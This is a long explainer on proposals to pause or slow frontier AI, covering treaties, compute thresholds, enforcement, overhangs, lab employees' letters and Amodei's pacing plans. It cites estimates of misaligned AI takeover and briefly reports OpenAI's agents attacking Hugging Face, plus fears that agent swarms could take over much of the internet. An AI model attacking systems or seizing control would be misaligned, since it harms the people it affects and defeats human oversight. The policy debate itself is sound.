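The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Later that year, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on pausing AI. Nobody there would argue for a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter as a compromise between stronger positions. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models, so the pause might have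 changed nothing.

The institute's second attempt was a one-sentence statement in October 2025. The statement, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

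PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty against training general models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the nonprofit ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years while they create institutions that can manage powerful AI.

MIRI's governance researchers have written a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ total arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training another like it. People could still use existing models, and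 companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The newest plan appears in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" but doesn't predict that it will happen, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

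| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Mainly the calendar |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
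| PauseAI | Training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 | No fixed period | An international agency | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, and AI that can improve itself or break out of confinement | 20 years | National regulators, then international bodies | Institutions and science good enough to keep powerful AI under control |
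| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | A strong record in alignment, expert consensus, and controls on misuse |
| *AI 2040* | Runaway AI progress, while slower development continues | About a decade | The United States and China | Solved alignment, with power spread widely |

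### Are any of these permanent bans?

None of the six texts proposes a permanent ban, and MIRI's draft is the most explicit about restarting development. In it, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project that proceeded cautiously. They conclude by looking forward to a superintelligence that benefits humanity "when eventually developed".

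She would face a difficulty later, because the treaty bans superintelligence and the researchers' record would therefore have to come from weaker systems. A cautious committee could doubt for a very long time that this record applied to a much more capable system.

The 2025 statement is vaguer because it sets no figure for "broad" or "strong". If 80% of alignment researchers were satisfied and 55% of the public wanted to go ahead, its signatories could disagree about whether to lift the prohibition. They already describe the statement differently. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, then quoted the two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

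Lifting the prohibition would require public support as well as safety. A comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, cites a poll in which only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. Daniel could sign the statement and then vote against superintelligence for the rest of his life. If most people agreed with him, the prohibition would become permanent under its existing wording.

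A commenter on *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* proposed a moratorium that would last until people could build superintelligence safely, or until the world collectively decided to accept the risk that remained after researchers had agreed on a solution. The public could therefore choose to proceed despite some risk, whereas under the 2025 statement it could only refuse, because scientists would still have to agree that the project was safe.

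PauseAI's condition might also be impossible to meet. Holly Elmore, a protest organiser, wrote in 2023 that people like her and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, in which researchers might solve alignment or governments might create effective regulations. She added that if alignment was never going to be possible, the pause would at least keep people alive. This is still a conditional halt, but its supporters have considered that it might never end and would accept that.

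*A Narrow Path* and *AI 2040* are the least like permanent bans because both include plans for what to build after the delay. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

### What people would do with the time

Every proposal gives alignment research more time. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who was writing only for himself, explains why this time matters in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. At each stage, developers must learn enough to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. Faster safety research helps, but if the next generation would still arrive too early, the only option left is to hold back capabilities.

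Governments need time as well. Scher and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse, and the concentration of power in whoever controlled the technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives Ruth much the same reason to wait. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wants to spread the change over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

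According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, people in the scenario spend that decade solving alignment, sharing the technology's power and keeping the changes reversible. Everyday life wouldn't feel like a pause, because the economy still grows explosively and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel might find this slowdown almost as alarming as the race.

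Critics doubt that researchers would use the time during a pause well. Nora Belrose, the leading opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research before modern AI existed had led people into dead ends, and that a halt would confine researchers to outdated models. Scott Alexander answered that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty to study in GPT-4. A halt now would leave them with far better models to study. But some problems may appear only in systems more capable than a treaty allows, and in that case each extra year spent on the same models would teach researchers less.

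### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky would use a long halt to increase human intelligence. He doubts that today's researchers can reliably tell a sound plan for aligning a superintelligence from one that only looks sound. Much smarter people might recognise a bad plan before anyone built a superintelligence that relied on it.

Embryo selection shows how far this idea is from present technology. A couple having fertility treatment creates several embryos, and a genetic test predicts which would have the highest IQ. Suppose the test accounts for a tenth of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. Siblings share much of their DNA, so only about half of the genetic variation appears among one couple's embryos. The predictions for those embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.1/2), or 3.4 points. The highest of ten predictions is typically 1.54 standard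 deviations above the average, so choosing that embryo gains about five points. A test that accounted for half the variation in IQ would raise the gain to nearly 12.

Twelve points would help a child at school but wouldn't produce researchers more capable than anyone alive today. To do that, scientists would need to edit many genes safely, repeat the selection over several generations, or find a method that works on adults. A child born two years into a halt wouldn't turn 25 until 27 years into it, which helps explain why Yudkowsky's plan needs decades. Changing adult brains could be faster, but nobody has shown how to do it.

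Smarter people might also be better at building dangerous AI. MIRI's founders had to give up the assumption that smarter machines would be more moral, and it isn't safe to assume this of people either. Enhanced people would at least start out with human feelings, though. Alexander pointed out that governments could ban genetic enhancement even more easily than AI.

A halt doesn't depend on this plan. Scher and colleagues don't include enhancement among their suggested conditions for lifting their restrictions, and LessWrong voters gave only moderate support to waiting decades for it. Ruth could support the treaty and leave the question to later governments.

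### A two-year pause at the right moment

Some supporters of a pause don't want it yet. In 2023 people called this a "surgical pause". Developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most informative models to study, and restart before a less careful rival caught up. If China were two years behind, the best pause would last just under two years. The plan is weak because nobody knows exactly when the danger begins or how large the lead is.

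A commenter on LessWrong has since argued in more detail for a two-year pause, starting around the time when AI could do all the work that safety research requires. Companies could still sell AI, find new uses for it and perhaps make it cheaper, but not make it generally more capable.

The reason for stopping there is that an AI that can do the work of AI researchers might improve itself from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. People would have only that long to decide whether to trust AI with the rest of the alignment work. The commenter guesses that developers would ordinarily devote about 7% of their effort to safety during that period. A two-year pause could give them ten times as long, with 70% of their effort going to safety, so they could do a hundred times as much safety work in total.

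The commenter estimates that this would reduce the risk of a misaligned AI taking over by about a half, or maybe a third, from 30% to about 15% or 20%.

The calculation also includes the people who would die waiting. The commenter treats an AI takeover as equivalent to three-fifths of humanity dying, and each year of delay as equivalent to 0.5% dying. A 30% chance of takeover is then equivalent to 18% of people dying (0.30 × 0.60). Cutting that chance by a third would be equivalent to saving 6% of people, while a two-year delay would be equivalent to 1% dying. On these numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes only about a fortieth of the takeover risk, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

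The commenter was answering someone who put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 4% and thought a one-year pause would hardly reduce it. That person believed safety research depends on learning from real-world use of AI, and that a pause would interrupt this learning. The commenter replied that extremely fast progress would interrupt it too, since experience with one system might not apply to its successor a few months later. The proposed pause would apply only if the step from superhuman AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI would otherwise take less than two and a half years.

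Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The two-year pause relies on roughly that kind of system. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers who tried to stop at the last safe moment might miss it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains a better one, which takes much more intrusive inspections. An early AGI might also be too weak to solve alignment, or might be misaligned itself.

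These are good reasons not to rely on the late pause alone. But if an AI at that level turned out to be useful and controllable, the earlier halt would have deprived researchers of their best tool. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% if developers make almost no effort. The ten years don't explain the whole difference, because a world able to agree on them would probably be more careful in other ways.

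### Progress that piles up during a halt

During a halt to training, chips still get faster and researchers still find ways to do more with the same chips. Writers call this stored-up capacity an overhang. When the halt ends, developers could use all these improvements at once, and a sudden jump in AI's power may be more dangerous than gradual progress because people have less chance to find problems in weaker systems.

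The size of the overhang depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If chips also doubled in performance for the same price every two years, developers could get about twice as much from the same budget after six months, and almost two million times as much (3¹⁰ × 2⁵) after ten years. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have created a small overhang, but a long halt that restricted only the size of training runs would create an enormous one.

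That is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research, although its authors say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Without the restriction, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹ after ten years, and a gaming computer doing 10¹³ operations per second could finish it in three weeks. A single discovery might reduce the number of operations faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

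Governments could also raise the limit in small steps after the halt ended, testing the models after each step. Belrose doubted they would manage this, because by then countries outside the agreement might be catching up and everyone would be in a hurry.

When *AI 2040* came out, some readers proposed the more drastic step of destroying many existing chips, so that the race couldn't restart at full speed if an agreement failed. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it had lost. They still left the chips in place because people could keep using safe AI and because governments are more likely to accept a milder treaty.

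### Countries that carry on, openly or in secret

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want a coalition that controls chip exports, offers members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and pressures countries that refuse to join. That pressure could start with sanctions and end with direct action to disrupt a project.

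In 2023, opponents of a pause expected a partial one to make things worse. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories in countries that hadn't paused, perhaps remotely. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and cited the successful agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued. Alexander noted that the danger of stopping alone isn't a reason to avoid negotiating, because a country can refuse to sign until enough others do.

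*Pause from behind* argues that a country losing the race may have a selfish reason to stop, because continuing forces the leader to hurry, which could kill everyone in both countries. As an invented example, suppose the country behind has a 10% chance of winning, and a close race carries a 40% risk that the winner's AI destroys humanity. If the country behind stops, it certainly loses, but the leader can afford to be careful and the risk falls to 25%. If winning is worth 1, extinction 0, and living in a world where the rival has won *v*, then racing is worth 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9*v*) and stopping is worth 0.75*v*. Stopping is better whenever *v* is above about 0.29.

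The argument fails if the leader keeps the extra time for itself and hurries anyway, so the losing side would need a way to check that this isn't happening, and would need to believe it could survive losing. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would let one country dominate the others completely. If it wouldn't, *v* is higher and the case for stopping is stronger.

Secret projects are harder to deal with than open refusal. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its rated speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the treaty's lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A thousand hidden chips, costing around $31 million, would reach the upper threshold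 in 23 days. Training a model that required a hundred times the upper threshold would take those thousand chips more than six years.

Inspectors could therefore miss a small violation and still catch a large one, as long as algorithms don't improve much. They would look for chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would also interview researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty to race that project.

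### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing a pause by tracking chips and questioning scientists would give governments new powers, and some people oppose a pause mainly for this reason. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with one of them, who distrusts the governments and committees that would run the pause. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, also warns that it could concentrate power or let authoritarian countries gain ground.

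Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their treaty. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence tomorrow, perhaps one to ten people would control it. The commenter who defended a two-year pause similarly argued that very fast progress makes an AI-assisted coup more likely because nobody else has time to react.

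These replies are persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is many decades away, the halt would create the new powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen for a long time. Alexander thought fears of a world dictatorship were silly because global treaties usually fail by being too weak, but an agreement could start out weak and become harsher. As hardware got cheaper, dangerous training would become possible on smaller computers, and enforcers would have to watch those too. Alexander himself doubted that the public would support a ban once it interfered with people's laptops.

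### A halt that never ends

Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He cited precedents such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, restrictions on genetic engineering, and nuclear regulation so strict that hardly anyone built a nuclear power station for decades. He thought an indefinite halt would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang at once, or need increasingly severe international pressure to stay in force.

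Manheim didn't believe that governments would keep a policy once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander was less sure. He thought people a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively California has stopped houses from being built without anything like a police state. He reasoned that a decades-long halt to AI was unlikely, but the history of regulation made him answer "maybe".

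He also thought a permanent halt would be dangerous. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would end in catastrophe or serious decline within a century at more than 50%. Readers objected that his evidence for the second estimate was thin, since several of the trends he cited have accompanied two centuries of growth. He did support a short, careful pause, because it could make AI much safer without leaving humanity to face the other dangers for long.

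A treaty could expire every ten years unless governments voted to renew it. Ruth might welcome that, because supporters of the halt would have to keep showing that it was necessary. But each vote would also give impatient governments a chance to end the halt before researchers had finished. MIRI's authors want the restrictions to last as long as the danger does. Daniel would prefer a treaty with no expiry date and a very demanding test for lifting the halt.

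## What do the different views imply for action now?

Only governments can sign a treaty, but individuals worried about AGI still have to decide whether to take a job at a frontier laboratory, where to donate, what to campaign for and which laws to support. Each position usually leads to the following answers.

| Choice | Permanent ban | Conditional halt | Build-first strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
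| Laboratory job | Refuse it | Refuse capabilities work; supporters disagree about safety work | Join the most careful laboratory |
| Money | Campaigns against AGI | Campaigns, treaty design and alignment research | Safety research on the latest models |
| Campaigning | Outlaw AGI for good (Stop AI) | Stop until certain conditions are met (MIRI, PauseAI) | Regulate every developer and keep building (Anthropic) |
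| Laws | A ban with no way back | A treaty, or limits on AI research | Testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit |

The most heated argument in late 2026 was among people who would all welcome a global halt but disagreed about what to do if nobody agreed to one.

### Should worried people leave the laboratories?

Scott Alexander set off the argument with his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a view he rejects. Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Companies and countries that take it seriously should also stop, whatever the others do.

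*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the careful laboratories to get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to work on safety, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. That plan depends on some careful people staying at the leading laboratories.

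The dispute depends on how likely humanity is to survive under Plan C, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global halt has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a halt and 50% under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%. If a wave of resignations raised the chance of a halt to 15% but cut the chance of surviving Plan C by a tenth, to 45%, the overall chance would fall to 52%, and the staff should stay. But if Plan C offered only a 10% chance, and the resignations cut that to 9%, the overall chance would rise from 18% to 21%. MIRI thinks a plan like this is nearly hopeless, so it has little to lose by telling people to leave.

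Mowshowitz thinks the odds aren't the only consideration, because it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, and so an employee needs an exceptionally good reason to stay. He also thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* gives this some support, crediting the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with making safety concerns mainstream. Coxon's example also helps the other side a little, since his resignation drew attention only because he had taken the job, and an employee can resign only once.

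Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on grounds of legitimacy. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an openly nationalistic plan from an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin thinks both plans amount to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first, though Alexander's sounds much wiser. He accuses Alexander of abandoning his earlier ideal of cooperation among people with different values. Alexander can fairly answer that he would much prefer a bargain, and that Plan C is for a world in which bargaining has failed. But the people who decide that it has failed would also be the ones who get to build the AI.

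Employees who own shares in an AI company also have a financial reason to find Plan C convincing, because they would get rich if the company grew. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the industry down. Karpf is criticizing self-regulation by companies, but the same worry applies to these employees. Their financial interest doesn't make the plan wrong, though it is a good reason for them to write down in advance what would make them resign and to show the list to someone outside the company.

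### Safety work and capabilities work

Effective altruists who accept jobs at AI labs disagree about whether to do capabilities work. The argument against it is that it makes the next model more powerful and makes it arrive sooner. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that a researcher who refuses to do it gives everyone else a little more time, even if nobody else refuses. Some of the people doing this work have doubts too. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote in July that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder.

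The best defence of capabilities work comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a post excerpted by Willison (2026), he says the strongest reason he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to secure infrastructure and stop rogue AI agents. He adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the same post said no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. So even this defence supports only some capabilities work, at less than full speed.

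Safety staff at the laboratories can study the newest models from the inside and use them as assistants. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks six extra months might be decisive. If that's right, the researchers with the best agents can do the most with the time, and many of those researchers work at the laboratories.

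The objection is that safety work also helps the company. A model that reliably does what customers ask is easier to sell, and a respected safety team makes it easier to hire people like Mei. A company can also move staff between the two kinds of job. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. That is welcome, but managers could later move them back.

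A safety job is still much easier to defend than a capabilities job, because it might make AI safer even if the company never slows down. Mei could take one without accepting the whole build-first strategy. Ruth might reasonably refuse such a job and do similar research elsewhere, with weaker models.

### Stopping alone, or only if others stop

Alexander's critics also disputed his picture of a company that pauses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a milder pause, in which one leading laboratory announces that it has halted its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a common definition. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

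A company that does this risks losing some months of its lead, but it does not risk its existence. Irving also disagrees with the common assumption that a company will more readily promise to stop if the promise depends on its rivals stopping too. Managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. An immediate pause needs no such judgement at the start, although the company would face the same problem later when deciding whether to resume.

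Individual researchers could try something similar. A LessWrong post of May 2026 proposed that they pledge to stop work if enough others sign. If the pledge took effect at 1,000 signatures, for example, nobody would have to quit until then, so the usual excuse that one resignation changes nothing would no longer apply. A count of signatures would also replace Irving's ambiguous evidence.

The count would have to be reliable, and many employees are reluctant to sign anything. A snapshot by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign that July's employees' letter, a much milder statement, did so anonymously. A pledge could also do the most damage to the most careful company. If employees signed it in the same proportions as the letter, Anthropic would lose about 10% of its staff and Google's AI teams about 2%. Setting a separate threshold for each company,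 and requiring all of them to be met before anyone stopped, would partly solve this. Timing also matters, because a strike by researchers loses power as AI takes over their work.

### Where to send money and whom to persuade

An older LessWrong post, *Our current big stupid*, complained that people who wanted to stop dangerous AI had spent a decade studying how to build AI. It urged them to prepare for a time when 40% of the public shared their fears, for example by working out how governments could control the supply of chips.

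One reader replied that the best use of effort depends on each approach's odds of success. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance with alignment work and a 5% chance with a campaign for a ban should fund the campaign, while someone who thinks alignment work gives humanity a 90% chance should keep funding that work.

Donors can support more than one approach. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has donated to MIRI and invested in Anthropic. Investing is different from donating, though, because an investor profits if the company grows.

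Campaigners for a halt try to reach both voters and officials. A PauseAI volunteer in the same discussion recommended emailing politicians and following up until they agree to meet, though the volunteer had written only a few times and received no reply. MIRI has relied more on its book. Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) offered readers 1,000 free electronic copies of the book for its first anniversary.

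*Testing Theories of American Politics*, a well-known paper that a participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned, is poor evidence that public campaigning is useless or that persuading a few powerful people is enough. In its model of which policies the United States adopts, the preferences of economic elites had a weight of 0.76 and those of average citizens 0.03. But another participant quoted Spencer Greenberg, the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, who noticed that the whole model explained 7% of the variation in what passed.

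### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures. It warns that automated AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of that research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

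OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. According to a tally in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind lab, based on staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. A larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei and Pachocki.

People who wanted different things could sign the letter because it calls only for the means to slow down. Among the signers, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that people must slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

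Soares went through the letter clause by clause. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, and called the final request "pretty decent". But he thought phrases such as "to realize AI's potential" made a deadly technology sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care. He would have written that the world may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". He thought "pace" was an excellent choice for the same reason, and said the letter noticeably raised his hopes that humanity would survive.

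One of his readers was less impressed, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, but this letter was addressed to a government that dislikes giving control to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials often don't know what is important, and that a credible public statement helps them justify acting.

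### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because competition law might forbid such an agreement. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical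 progress".

He still thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense. He writes that models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His position is close to the old argument for a "surgical pause", except that he wants to slow development rather than stop it.

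Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. He saw no need to wait for an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors, but insisted that a handful of organisations mustn't control AI. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

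On 30 November Amodei followed this with a proposal for legislation, along with the delays at Anthropic. He wants compulsory risk assessments, government-approved testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, and powers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. He still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

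### How much slower?

The AI Futures Project, which wants an international slowdown, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and estimated how much time its measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
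|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day version, if it keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a very uncertain model, and the first row generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next big training run does even less, and it sets Anthropic back much more than it slows down AI. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research at the company continues during those six weeks, so most of the progress still happens.

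Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doesn't expect a domestic slowdown to be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. That fallback is closer to Alexander's than to the view that everyone must stop regardless of what others do.

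### Which laws can they all support?

Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and both men want companies to disclose serious incidents. OpenAI has since begun to admit evaluators in some form. These measures are useful whether AGI development halts or continues. Mei's laboratory could use them to show that it keeps its promises, and Ruth would need inspectors for any treaty.

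The same is true of the tools the employees asked for. MIRI has found that an inspector could repeat part of an AI computation and get exactly the same internal numbers if the developer reports enough detail. That could help governments check what a data centre has been doing without relying on its owner's word. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its untuned models predict text as a rough measure of how fast AI is improving. A government would need a measure like this to enforce any speed limit.

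Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, and tentatively supports three chip bills that Amodei favours as a way to restrain China.

They disagree about binding limits. Amodei would let officials block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Lifland supports giving governments that power but would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, because the science of judging whether a model is safe is still poor. Alexander also prefers a direct limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, he asks readers to support a special session of California's legislature and to press for a cap on the speed of automated research. The state's governor has so far listed such a cap only as a vague possibility. Representative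 Greg Casar rejects all these compromises. He answered Amodei's proposal by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026).

The year's calls to slow down narrowed the disagreement in substance. Amodei thought a pause was pointless in 2023, but by the end of 2026 he was asking for a legal limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic had also delayed its own work. Supporters of a halt and the head of a leading laboratory now agree that AI is moving too fast and that governments should be able to restrain it.

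But they disagree more than the word "pacing" suggests. Amodei talks about gaining a year or two, while Lifland talks about many years, which would mean calling off the race rather than slowing it. They also disagree about whether a leading company or country should stop before its rivals agree to. Daniel gets almost nothing from the new consensus, because hardly anyone in it wants to end AI development for good. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised in the same statement to fight any attempt to pause forever.
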